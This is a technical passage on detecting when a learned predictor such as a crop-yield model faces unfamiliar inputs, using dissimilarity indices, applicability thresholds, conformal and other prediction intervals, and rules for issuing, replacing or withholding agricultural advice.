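1. **Scale the variables.** Subtract each covariate's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that degrees and millimetres become comparable.
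2. **Weight them by importance.** Multiply each scaled covariate by its importance in the trained predictor. For their random forests, this was the increase in squared error after shuffling that covariate's values.
3. **Find the nearest case.** Calculate the straight-line distance from the new input to every training case and keep the smallest, d.
4. **Divide by the mean distance.** Divide d by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training cases.

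The result is the dissimilarity index, DI = d / d̄. It is 0 for an exact match and above 1 if the distance to the nearest past case is greater than the average distance between past cases. With only one covariate, the first two steps cancel out, because they multiply d and d̄ by the same number. The average distance between maize seasons is 2.13 °C, so the 35 °C season has an index of 3 / 2.13 = 1.41.

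The index measures how little the archive contains about an input, not the prediction error. Seasons of 23 °C and 35 °C each lie 3 °C from their nearest case, so both score 1.41. The yield curve is flat around 23 °C, so k-NN correctly predicts 8 t/ha there, but at 35 °C it is wrong by 2.72 t/ha.

The weights in the second step can hide the change that matters. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's examples, importance ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a change of four standard deviations in the least important covariate counted only as much as a change of half a standard deviation in the most important one. This is reasonable if importance stays the same. But a covariate that hardly varied in the archive, such as carbon dioxide over a few years, gets almost no weight however far it later moves. Rainfall may also matter little in the cool seasons that make up the maize archive but a great deal in hot ones.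 Meyer and Pebesma allow experts to set the weights instead, which would be safer for such covariates.

Transforming a covariate also changes the index. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a forest's predictions unchanged but alters the distances between cases. The flattened snow-height scale in NXD2000, for example, makes record values look familiar.

### From the index to the area of applicability

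The engineer needs a threshold to turn the index into a flag. Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the inputs for which the cross-validation error holds on average, and they derive the threshold from the cross-validation. They calculate each training case's index using only its distance to cases in other folds, because the predictor was trained on only those cases when it was tested on that one. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values.

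They chose that percentile by simulation. In 972 artificial mapping tasks across Europe, they trained forests on 25 to 100 locations and compared the predictions with the known truth everywhere else. Among six candidate percentiles, the 95th made the average error inside the area almost equal to the cross-validation error. In one task they describe in detail, the error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. The index correlated with the absolute error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of the individual trees' predictions did not match the pattern of the errors.

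The threshold depends heavily on how the seasons are divided into folds. The maize seasons are 0.2 °C apart, so if the engineer leaves out one at a time, every index is 0.2 / 2.13 = 0.094. The threshold is then also 0.094, and the system flags every season hotter than 32.2 °C. Leave-one-out validation measures how well the predictor does when the nearest past season is 0.2 °C away, and the limit is correct for that purpose.

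In blocked validation, the engineer leaves out a whole range of temperatures at once, so the nearest remaining season is further away in temperature. The table shows the results for blocks about 1 °C and 2 °C wide.

| Left out each time | Threshold, 95th percentile | Hottest season that passes | Hottest season that passes under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One season | 0.094 | 32.2 °C | 32.2 °C |
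| A block of about 1 °C | 0.47 | 33.0 °C | 33.2 °C |
| A block of about 2 °C | 0.94 | 34.0 °C | 34.75 °C |

All of these thresholds flag the 35 °C season, but they disagree about cooler ones. With 2 °C blocks, the threshold does not flag a 33.9 °C season, although k-NN recommends the wrong variety for it. The cross-validation error is also misleading, because it averages only 0.35 t/ha over all held-out seasons, mainly because most of them lie on the flat part of the curve, while the k-NN error between 32 and 34 °C averages 1.12 t/ha. The blocks should therefore be no wider than the step beyond the record for which the system has passed its acceptance test. The engineer should also report the error of the hottest block separately.

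A threshold is meaningful only together with the error estimate from the same cross-validation. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma used clustered training points. Random folds gave a small area within the threshold, with an estimated error of 0.021 and a true error of 0.024. Folds that left out whole clusters gave a larger area, with an estimated error of 0.039 and a true error of 0.043. An agency that combined the larger area with the smaller error estimate would understate the true error by about half.

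### Where versions of the method differ

The last column of the table uses a later rule. According to *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023), the version of the method published in 2021 sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range. This limit is the same as the older rule's if all training values are equal, but wider if they vary a lot.

Software packages also calculate the training values differently. CAST scales the covariates and averages the distances over the whole archive. Mahoney's package, waywiser, does both separately for each fold, excluding the held-out cases so that they cannot influence their own scores. When the hottest 2 °C block is held out, the 32 °C season has an index of 0.94 with CAST's method and 1.36 with waywiser's, because the remaining seasons are closer together. Mahoney notes that waywiser's thresholds are generally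 slightly higher.

In CAST, the importance weights are optional, and the user can choose the Mahalanobis distance instead of the straight-line one. Meyer and colleagues describe repeating the validation with different numbers of clusters, from three large ones down to single cases. This tests the predictor over a wider range of distances and will probably raise the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 from one setup is not comparable with 0.5 from another, so an agency should record the package, version, folds and weights along with the threshold.

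### Local point density

The dissimilarity index depends on a single past case, so one isolated record can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Suppose the maize archive also contained one season of 34.8 °C, with a yield of 4.16 t/ha. The index of the 35 °C season would fall from 1.41 to 0.08, and the season would pass even the strictest check in the table. But k-NN would average the 34.8 °C season with four from 31.4 to 32 °C and predict 6.14 t/ha, still more than 2 t/ha too high.

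CAST closes this gap by computing the local point density, which is the number of training cases within the threshold distance of the new input. If the threshold corresponds to 1 °C, the density is 11 at 29 °C but only 1 at 35 °C. For k-NN, a density below k means that at least one of the k nearest neighbours lies beyond the threshold distance, so k is a natural minimum density.

The density also helps the operator find faulty records. If someone had typed 34.8 instead of 24.8, the index would be useless near 35 °C, but a density of 1 would prompt the operator to check the record.

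### The objection from high dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation says little about accuracy. They use the convex hull to define it and cite a theorem about cases spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new case almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of past cases exceeds roughly

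2^(d/2) / d

This is about 50 cases for d = 20 but 11 trillion for d = 100. Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal features that a trained network calculates from photographs and checked whether test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 features, 90 per cent of the test images were inside, but this fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks classify test images very well, they conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

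*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already stated that predictors for high-dimensional data have to extrapolate in this sense even if the distribution never changes. For constraint learning, where an optimiser searches for the best input to a learned predictor, *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says that the hull may be too strict and describes a version enlarged by a margin.

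The objection is convincing against using the hull as a yes-or-no test, because a check that flags 99 per cent of ordinary inputs is useless for a system that reads whole weather maps. But the objection does not show that unfamiliar inputs are safe. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were ordinary even though they lay outside the hull, whereas a 35 °C season lies outside because it is hotter than any season in the training data.

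Distance can still separate these two situations if it uses the relevant variables. Suppose an input has 100 independent covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance between two cases is √200, or 14.1. If one covariate moves four standard deviations from its average, the typical distance to a past case rises only to 14.7, which is well within the normal variation. With three relevant covariates instead of 100, the same change raises the distance from 2.4 to 4.6. Leaving out irrelevant covariates, or giving them small weights, therefore makes the heat easier to detect.

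There is some evidence that such distances predict error. Meyer and Pebesma's correlation of 0.71 came from a task with 19 climate variables, only six of which influenced the outcome. Qiao (2018) divided Eurasia into six regions, fitted 11 kinds of model that predict where a species can live, and tested them on the regions left out. The models scored lower in regions with less familiar environments. However, Meyer and Pebesma simulated outcomes that depended almost entirely on the covariates, so missing coverage was the main source of error. They expect distance to predict error less well where the covariates explain less of the outcome, as is usually the case for crop yields. An engineer should therefore measure the relationship between distance and error on held-out cases before relying on it, especially for a deep network with thousands of inputs.

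### What input checks cannot detect

All of these checks compare recorded inputs with recorded inputs, so they miss any problem that leaves the inputs looking normal.

NXD-REG missed the weak layers of 1989/90 because its inputs did not include snow stability. The same problem can arise when a model uses a covariate as a proxy for the real cause. Elith and colleagues point out that several indirect variables may together represent an unmeasured cause well until the correlations between them change. A check on combinations of inputs can detect that change only if it appears in the recorded variables.

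If a new pest changes the relation between temperature and yield and halves the yield in a 29 °C season, the index is still zero, but the prediction is 4 t/ha too high.

The check can miss an unfamiliar temperature if the system receives the wrong value. If a calibration error lowers the input from 35 to 32 °C, the index falls from 1.41 to zero, and the local line predicts 6.4 t/ha instead of the correct 4.0. Comparing the sensor with its neighbours may reveal the fault. A forecast of the average outcome can cause a similar problem, because a season that turns out at 35 °C may enter the system as 32 °C. If the forecast includes a range of possible temperatures, the engineer should run the check on the whole range and not only on its average.

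If the predictor uses anomalies from a moving baseline, the engineer should run the check on the original temperatures as well.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Using the 95th percentile as the cutoff makes two average errors agree, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does. Meyer and Pebesma recommend it with reservations, because their simulations all had a similar design. An agency that knows roughly how much harm its mistakes do can choose a better cutoff.

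A false flag is a flag on an input for which the advice would have been right. It costs the user the difference between that advice and the less specific fallback. A missed flag is an unflagged input for which the advice is wrong, and its cost is the harm that the fallback would have avoided. If p is the probability that the advice is wrong at a given index, flagging is worthwhile when

p · (cost of a missed flag) > (1 − p) · (cost of a false flag)

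Rearranged, this means flagging when p exceeds

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a missed flag)

If a missed flag does nine times as much harm as a false one, the system should flag inputs whose advice has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The engineer can estimate that chance by grouping the hold-out test cases by their index and finding the share of wrong advice in each group. The following numbers are invented, and the last column counts a false flag as 1 and a missed flag as 9.

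| Dissimilarity index | Test cases | Wrong advice | Share wrong | Total cost with the threshold at the top of this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 140 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 120 |
| Above 0.8 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 180 (no flags) |

The best threshold is 0.5, where the share of wrong advice passes 10 per cent. It produces 46 false flags and misses 6 mistakes. A stricter threshold of 0.2 would catch four more mistakes but add 76 false flags.

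The choice of threshold is uncertain with so few cases. Even if the cases are independent, six wrong recommendations out of 40 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6 to 30 per cent. If the costs are also uncertain, the engineer should repeat the calculation with a range of values and check whether the threshold changes. For the maize advisory, the test cases should come from the hot side of the archive, because cool seasons with the same index would make the advice look safer than it is.

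The best threshold depends only on the chance of wrong advice at each index, not on how often that index occurs. Warming will therefore increase the number of flags, but this is not a reason to raise the threshold. If the flags become too frequent to be useful, the agency needs outcomes from the flagged conditions, and a field trial would add the most information where the indices are highest.

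## Stating uncertainty that grows with unfamiliarity

A forecaster can see from a flag that an input is unfamiliar, but a farmer or a flood agency also needs to know how far off the prediction could be. The usual way to express this is a prediction interval, such as 6 to 7 t/ha with 90 per cent confidence. Intervals are reliable if their coverage, the share that contain the true outcome, matches the stated confidence. Many methods come close to this for familiar inputs, but most fail outside the training range because their intervals widen too little or not at all.

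### Noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation in outcomes that remains when the inputs are the same. For example, hail may hit only one of two fields that had equally warm summers. The second is lack of data, which leaves us unsure of the curve that connects inputs to outcomes. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Data from more seasons at the same temperature reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise.

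The maize example has no noise, so all the uncertainty at 35 °C comes from lack of data. If yields varied around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, even someone who knew the curve exactly would need an interval of about 3.0 to 5.0 t/ha at 35 °C to contain the yield 95 per cent of the time. A predictor trained without data from such seasons needs a wider interval.

The simplest interval for a k-NN predictor uses the spread of the neighbours' outcomes. The yields of the five hottest seasons have a standard deviation of 0.25 t/ha, so two standard deviations either side of their mean give 6.2 to 7.2 t/ha at 35 °C, but the true yield there is 4.0 t/ha. The interval is the same at 40 °C, where the crop fails completely, and just as wide at 31 °C, where the prediction is correct.

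This happens because the spread measures only how much outcomes vary among the neighbours, not how far the neighbours are from the new season. Avalanche services that use nearest neighbours have the same problem. If all ten neighbours had danger level 4, their spread would be zero, even if the correct level for the new day was 5.

### Which intervals widen outside the data

In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, presented what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. It covered only classification, where a model chooses between categories. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested methods that predict numbers, which is closer to what most advisory systems do. They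 compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, asked each for 95 per cent intervals, and made the test harder in three steps:

- **Familiar cases:** a random split of the data.
- **Partial shift:** new cases concentrated at one end of the range but still overlapping with the training data.
- **Hard shift:** in five datasets, new cases entirely beyond the training range, such as a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours after training on the rest. In the other two, a new regime, such as an air-quality sensor's first winter.

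The table shows average results for four of the methods. The last column gives the width of the intervals relative to the full range of outcomes in the dataset.

| Method | Coverage, familiar cases | Coverage, partial shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
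| Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

Eleven of the 12 methods always gave an interval, and under hard shift their average coverage was between 40 and 75 per cent. Coverage was lower on the five datasets that required extrapolation, averaging 46 per cent. The ranking of the methods varied so much between datasets that Lawal and colleagues could not detect a consistently best method, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out. None of the datasets concerns crops, snow or rivers. The reasons for the failures are more useful than the ranking, because they follow from how the methods work.

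#### Quantile forests

A quantile forest keeps the past outcomes in each of its final groups and takes the interval from their distribution. Beyond the last split, therefore, neither the prediction nor the interval changes. On a dataset of buildings' heating needs, the forest was trained on glazing ratios up to 25 per cent. It predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40 per cent glazing, the same as for 25 per cent. The true average was 25.4, and only 2 per cent of the intervals contained the true value. On a dataset about the resistance of yacht hulls at high speed, none of the intervals from tree-based methods contained the true value.

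#### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each member predicts a mean and a noise variance, and the total variance has two parts, as Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, set out:

total variance = average of the members' noise variances + variance of the members' means

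The second term measures disagreement and is meant to represent lack of data. To test it, Blørstad and colleagues removed cases with the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of values for two inputs from the training data, then predicted those cases. The disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble rose from 0.001 to 0.386 on California housing data, but only from 0.000 to 0.001 on data about diabetes patients. This small rise may have been appropriate, since the errors on the diabetes data also seem to have changed little.

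Ensemble disagreement is a poor estimate of the size of the error. In the California test, the total variance of 0.417 implies a typical error of about 0.65, more than three times the ensemble's actual error of about 0.18, so the ensemble overstated its uncertainty. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, ensembles usually understated it, giving intervals that were too narrow. Disagreement was better at ranking cases. Under hard shift, the correlation between interval width and error size had a median of 0.65 across datasets, so a forecaster could use the width to decide which predictions to check first.

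Ensemble members can also agree and all be wrong. If every network learns from the maize archive that yields fall by 0.8 t/ha per degree, they will all predict 4.0 t/ha at 35 °C, even if the crop fails completely above 34 °C.

#### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does widen its intervals with distance, but only up to a limit. With the exponential kernel used earlier for the maize archive, the standard deviation at d degrees above the hottest season is

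τ · √(1 − e^(−2d/ℓ))

Here ℓ is the length scale, again 1 °C, and τ is the prior standard deviation, which the engineer chooses or estimates from the archive. The square root is never greater than 1, so the stated uncertainty never exceeds τ. Past yields have a standard deviation of about 0.5 t/ha. With that value for τ, the 95 per cent interval at 35 °C is 6.7 to 8.6 t/ha, far above the true yield of 4.0 t/ha. For the interval to reach 4.0, τ would have to be about 1.9 t/ha, almost four times the standard deviation of past yields.

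The benchmark results depend heavily on such settings. With one common kernel, the Gaussian process's intervals covered every new case in a dataset on ship engines but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by its performance on familiar data reduced coverage to 80 per cent there, but raised it from 8 to 48 per cent on the heating data. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on familiar validation data had a correlation of only 0.04 with improvement under hard shift. An engineer who expects extrapolation should therefore compare the intervals from several kernels rather than rely on the one with the best validation score.

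### Intervals from an assumed maximum slope

An engineer can make an interval grow with distance by assuming a limit L on how fast the outcome changes with the input. If a past case xᵢ had the outcome yᵢ, and there is no noise, the outcome at x must lie between

yᵢ − L · |x − xᵢ| and yᵢ + L · |x − xᵢ|

The 32 °C season yielded 6.4 t/ha. If yield can change by at most 1.0 t/ha per degree, the yield at 35 °C, 3 °C away, is between 3.4 and 9.4 t/ha, which includes the true value of 4.0. A limit of 0.5 gives a range of 4.9 to 7.9 t/ha, which is too high. Yield in the archive falls by 0.8 t/ha per degree, which rules out the limit of 0.5 in advance but cannot confirm that 1.0 is high enough. If the crop failed completely at 35 °C, the limit would have to be above about 2.1 for the range to include zero.

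| | 33 °C | 35 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yield, t/ha | 5.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Neighbour spread, two standard deviations | 6.2 to 7.2 | 6.2 to 7.2 | 6.2 to 7.2 |
| Gaussian process, τ = 0.5 t/ha | 6.3 to 8.1 | 6.7 to 8.6 | 6.7 to 8.7 |
| Maximum slope of 1.0 t/ha per degree | 5.4 to 7.4 | 3.4 to 9.4 | 0 to 14.4 |

Only the slope-based interval contains the true yield at all three temperatures. Up to 33.4 °C, its lower end stays above the advice threshold of 5 t/ha, so the system can confidently recommend the ordinary variety, provided the slope limit is right. At 35 °C, the interval does not settle which variety to plant. At 40 °C, its upper end of 14.4 t/ha is absurd, but assuming that more heat never raises the yield lowers it to 6.4 t/ha.

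Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the slope limits from the data, calculate a range from each past case and keep the tightest bounds. The upper and lower bounds coincide within the observed region, so the method changes nothing for familiar inputs, and the gap between the bounds can serve as a score of unfamiliarity. They also apply the bounds to quantiles, so an engineer can take the lower bound for the 5th percentile of yields and the upper bound for the 95th to get an interval that allows for both noise and lack of data.

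Another version limits how fast the slope can change instead of limiting the slope itself. For the maize season at 35 °C, this gives an upper bound of 4.0 t/ha, the same as assuming that the decline never becomes less steep. It gives no useful lower bound.

Noise makes the maximum slope hard to estimate. If yields have a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, two seasons only 0.2 °C apart will typically differ by 0.7 t/ha through noise alone, which looks like a slope of 3.5 t/ha per degree. The engineer should therefore estimate the slope from a smoothed curve, ask an agronomist whether it could be steeper in greater heat, and then widen the interval at both ends to allow for noise.

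### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval around any predictor by looking at the errors it has made on other cases. The split version has four steps:

1. Fit the predictor on one part of the archive.
2. Calculate its absolute error on each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration cases.
3. For 90 per cent confidence, take the error with rank 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th.
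4. Add this error to the new prediction, and subtract it, to get the ends of the interval.

The method is valid for any curve shape and any noise distribution, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The error on the new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A season hotter than all the calibration seasons breaks exchangeability, because its error is likely to be the largest.

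Suppose the maize engineer fits k-NN to every second season, starting with the coolest, and calibrates it on the 15 others. With 15 calibration seasons, a 90 per cent interval extends above and below the prediction by the largest calibration error, which is 0.48 t/ha, from the season at 31.8 °C. The prediction at 35 °C is now 7.04 t/ha, so the interval is 6.56 to 7.52 t/ha. The interval has the same width for every season, however hot.

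In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the average coverage of split conformal prediction on familiar cases was close to the stated 95 per cent on every dataset. Under hard shift, coverage averaged 48 per cent. Under partial shift, it averaged 89 per cent but only 79 per cent in the worst group of cases, which in several datasets was the group furthest from the training data. Even where the coverage guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases.

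Repeated measurements can break exchangeability even without a shift. In a dataset on aircraft engines, calibrating on random rows put measurements from the same engine in both the training and calibration data, which made the calibration errors too small. Coverage on new engines fell from 96 to 90 per cent. For crops and avalanches, the engineer should keep each season or winter whole when splitting the data, as in a hold-out test.

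A change to the second step makes the interval grow with distance. The engineer divides each calibration error by the case's average distance to its neighbours, takes the ratio at the required rank, and multiplies it by the new season's average distance. In the maize example the largest ratio is 0.71 t/ha per degree, and the new season is on average 3.8 °C from its neighbours, which gives an interval of 4.4 to 9.7 t/ha. This interval still misses the true yield, by 0.4 t/ha, but it includes yields below the advice threshold. Lawal and colleagues tested a related method that divides errors by the standard deviation of a Gaussian process. Under hard shift its coverage was 75 per cent, the highest of the methods that always answered, but its intervals were two-thirds as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Neither version has a guarantee outside the data, because both assume that errors keep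 growing with distance, or with the stated uncertainty, at the rate seen in the archive.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for inputs whose distribution has changed but still overlaps with the old one. Their method gives each calibration error a weight w(xᵢ), the density ratio at that input, so that errors from conditions now more common count for more. The new case also has a weight, w(x). Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The share of the total weight that belongs to the new case is

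w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

For a 90 per cent interval, the method adds up the errors' weights, starting with the smallest error, until they reach 90 per cent of the total. The error at that point sets the interval's width.

One test of weighted prediction intervals used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, split at random 5,000 times. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals covered 90.2 per cent of cases without a shift but 82.2 per cent after an artificial shift. Weighting with the true density ratios raised coverage to 90.8 per cent, and weighting with ratios estimated by a classifier raised it to 91.0 per cent. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split than that of ordinary intervals without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

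#### When the interval is infinite

Suppose 99 calibration weights add up to 49.5 and the new case has a weight of 6. The new case then makes up 6 / 55.5, or 10.8 per cent, of the total weight. The known errors make up only the other 89.2 per cent, so a 90 per cent interval has to include the infinite error and is therefore infinite. Any weight above 5.5 would have this effect. At 80 per cent confidence the limit rises to about 12.4, so the same case would get a finite interval.

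An infinite interval is useless as a yield forecast, but it indicates that the archive has too few cases like the new one to support an interval at that confidence without an added assumption. The 35 °C maize season lies outside the support of the archive, so it holds practically all the weight, and the interval is infinite at any confidence level. The ordinary conformal interval of 6.56 to 7.52 t/ha is wrong, although it looks much more precise.

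Of the 12 methods in the benchmark, only the weighted method could decline to answer in this way. It declined in 98 per cent of cases on the five datasets that required extrapolation. For the power plant in the hottest hours, it declined in 95 per cent of cases and covered 93 per cent of the rest.

Short archives produce infinite intervals even under a moderate shift. With 31 calibration seasons whose weights average 1, a 90 per cent interval is infinite when the new season's weight exceeds 31/9, or about 3.4. If temperatures are normally distributed, this happens in about 23 per cent of new seasons when the mean has risen by one standard deviation, and in about 65 per cent when it has risen by two. In the benchmark's partial-shift test, the method gave no finite interval for 76 per cent of the yacht cases, where the effective sample size was only 7.

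#### How estimated weights can hide the problem

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* presents the weighted method for a known density ratio. An advisory service has to estimate the ratio, usually with a classifier and a sample of new inputs, which could come from climate projections. If the classifier gives an input a probability of 1 of being new, the weight is infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues found that this happened in about 2 per cent of cases when they used random forests as the classifier. It caused numerical problems, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

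That limit caps the weight at 0.99/0.01 = 99. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1, a new case with a weight of 99 holds 9 per cent of the total weight, so its 90 per cent interval is finite. The true weight may be infinite, but the user sees an ordinary interval. Smooth classifiers such as logistic regression can have the same effect without a cap, because they never assign a probability of exactly 1.

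The benchmark provides some evidence of this. In the partial-shift test on concrete, Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights. The method declined for 35 per cent of cases with these weights, but for only 26 per cent with estimated ones. Over six datasets the difference was small (28 against 26 per cent), and coverage of the answered cases did not differ significantly, so most infinite intervals came from small effective samples rather than errors in the weights. Under hard shift, all the concrete cases lay beyond the training range, but the method still answered for 3 per cent of them, about eight in each run. Its intervals covered only 67 per cent of the cases it answered.

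A service should therefore record the largest weight before any cap, along with the effective sample size, and treat a capped weight as infinite. It should also keep the distance check, because the check does not depend on the classifier.

Like distance checks, weights depend only on the inputs, so they cannot correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. In the benchmark's two tests with a new regime, the weighted method covered 95 and 97 per cent of the cases it answered, but it had no guarantee of doing so.

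### Adaptive conformal inference

If outcomes arrive regularly, a system can adjust its intervals after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error setting, the share of misses that the conformal method aims for when it calculates the next interval. The update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here α is the desired share of misses, αₜ is the current setting, and errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much the setting changes after each outcome. A miss lowers the setting and generally widens the next interval, while a hit raises the setting slightly. If the setting falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite.

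With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.01, one miss lowers the setting to 0.10 + 0.01 · (0.10 − 1) = 0.091. With 99 calibration errors, the interval then uses the 91st smallest error instead of the 90th. The setting would fall below zero only after 12 misses in a row, which would take 12 years for a maize advisory with one outcome a season.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the target whatever happens to the data. After T outcomes, the difference is at most

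(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T · γ)

where α₁ is the initial setting. With the values above, this comes to 91/T. After 31 seasons the bound is 2.9, which says nothing, because two shares can never differ by more than 1. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes 1,820 outcomes, which is about five years of daily forecasts or 18 centuries of harvests.

A larger step makes the system react faster but can make its intervals uninformative. With a step of 0.5, a single miss lowers the setting from 0.10 to −0.35, and each hit raises it by only 0.05. The next seven seasons would then get infinite intervals. These all count as hits under the guarantee, so a system can meet its target by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and infinite ones that give no information.

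The method is better suited to daily forecasts, such as river levels. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 when predicting the daily volatility of share prices, and coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90 per cent even where a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis. A flood agency would still need to check the dangerous days separately, because a 90 per cent target allows about 36 misses a year and every flood day could be among them.

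Later work has tried to speed up the adjustment. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts (2022)* points out that, apart from the long-run bound, much of the original theory assumes that the predictor and the reference errors never change, although both need updating during a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift (2025)* states that most existing methods still adapt slowly and proposes a faster one. Even a faster method of this kind learns from outcomes, so it cannot widen the interval for the first 35 °C season until after the harvest.

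## Issuing, replacing or withholding advice, and monitoring after release

By the time farmers choose their seed, the system may have flagged the coming 35 °C season and given its prediction a very wide interval. The agency still has to decide what to tell farmers, and it should set the rule for that decision well before sowing, when nobody is under pressure to send advice.

### Four responses to an input

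| Response | When it fits | Maize example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue as usual | No flag, and the whole interval lies on one side of the advice threshold | 29 °C |
| Issue with wider uncertainty | A flag, but the widened interval still lies on one side of the threshold | 33 °C, where a slope limit of 1.0 t/ha per degree gives 5.4 to 7.4 t/ha |
| Switch to a fallback | The widened interval includes the threshold, and the fallback does not depend on the missing cases | 35 °C, using the process-based crop model |
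| Withhold | Neither predictor has passed a test near this input | 40 °C, if nobody has grown either variety in such heat |

Climatology is the easiest fallback to build, but it is useless for the maize advisory. None of the 31 past seasons yielded less than 5 t/ha, so the climatological estimate of the chance of failure is zero. A more cautious estimate, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, is 1/33, or 3 per cent. Climatology works better for outcomes that climate change has affected only slightly.

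A human forecaster can use knowledge that no archive contains, as avalanche forecasters do when they read a list of similar past days. An agronomist could review each flagged district, although nobody can review millions of messages individually.

### The cost-loss calculation

Suppose the hardier variety yields 0.5 t/ha less than the ordinary one in a normal season. In a failed season, when the ordinary variety yields less than 5 t/ha, choosing the hardier one saves 2 t/ha before subtracting that cost. If p is the chance of failure, the average gain from planting it is

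2p − 0.5 t/ha

The gain is positive when p exceeds 0.5/2, or 25 per cent. Meteorologists call this fraction the cost-loss ratio.

None of the five nearest neighbours of the 35 °C season failed, so the k-NN system reports a zero chance of failure and recommends the ordinary variety. If the agency runs the crop model on a range of possible temperatures for the season, and the yield falls below 5 t/ha in 60 per cent of the runs, the average gain from the hardier variety is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 t/ha, and the advice changes to the hardier variety.

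This advice holds even if the fallback is quite wrong, because the hardier variety remains the better choice as long as the true chance of failure is above 25 per cent. If the true chance is 10 per cent, farmers who follow the fallback lose 0.3 t/ha on average. The agency may also think the crop model could be worthless and the true chance zero. The hardier variety is still the better choice unless the agency puts the probability of this above 58 per cent, the point at which the overall chance of failure falls to about 25 per cent (0.42 × 60 per cent).

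An error in the other direction is harder to notice. In the crop model, yields fall by 0.7 t/ha per degree, so it predicts failure only above 34.3 °C, but true yields drop below 5 t/ha at 33.75 °C. In a season of 34 °C, the crop model and k-NN both wrongly recommend the ordinary variety. Their agreement would reassure an operator who did not know that both overestimate yields.

Averaging the two predictors is also risky. The average of 0 and 60 per cent is 30 per cent, which is still high enough to recommend the hardier variety. But if the agency averages the crop model with three learned predictors that all give zero, the result is 15 per cent, and the agency would go back to recommending the ordinary variety. When an input is flagged, the agency should exclude predictors whose training data contained no failures.

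### For and against withholding

If the agency issues no advice, farmers use their own judgement. Suppose that all farmers follow advice when they receive it, and that without it 30 per cent would choose the hardier variety, perhaps because they have heard that the summer will be hot. The table gives the average gain compared with everyone planting the ordinary variety.

| What the agency does | True chance of failure 60% | True chance of failure 10% |
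|---|---|---|
| Issues the k-NN advice (ordinary variety) | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds advice | +0.21 t/ha | −0.09 t/ha |
| Issues the fallback's advice (hardier variety) | +0.70 t/ha | −0.30 t/ha |

Here, withholding advice is better than giving wrong advice but worse than giving right advice. It could be the best choice if farmers' own guesses were better than the advice from either predictor, for instance if the farmers who chose the hardier variety mostly had the driest soils.

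Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, turn this comparison into a rule that an agency should not send a forecast that is less accurate than what the recipients already know. A poor forecast does little harm to farmers who combine it with their own knowledge, but others will take it at face value and give up a better guess.

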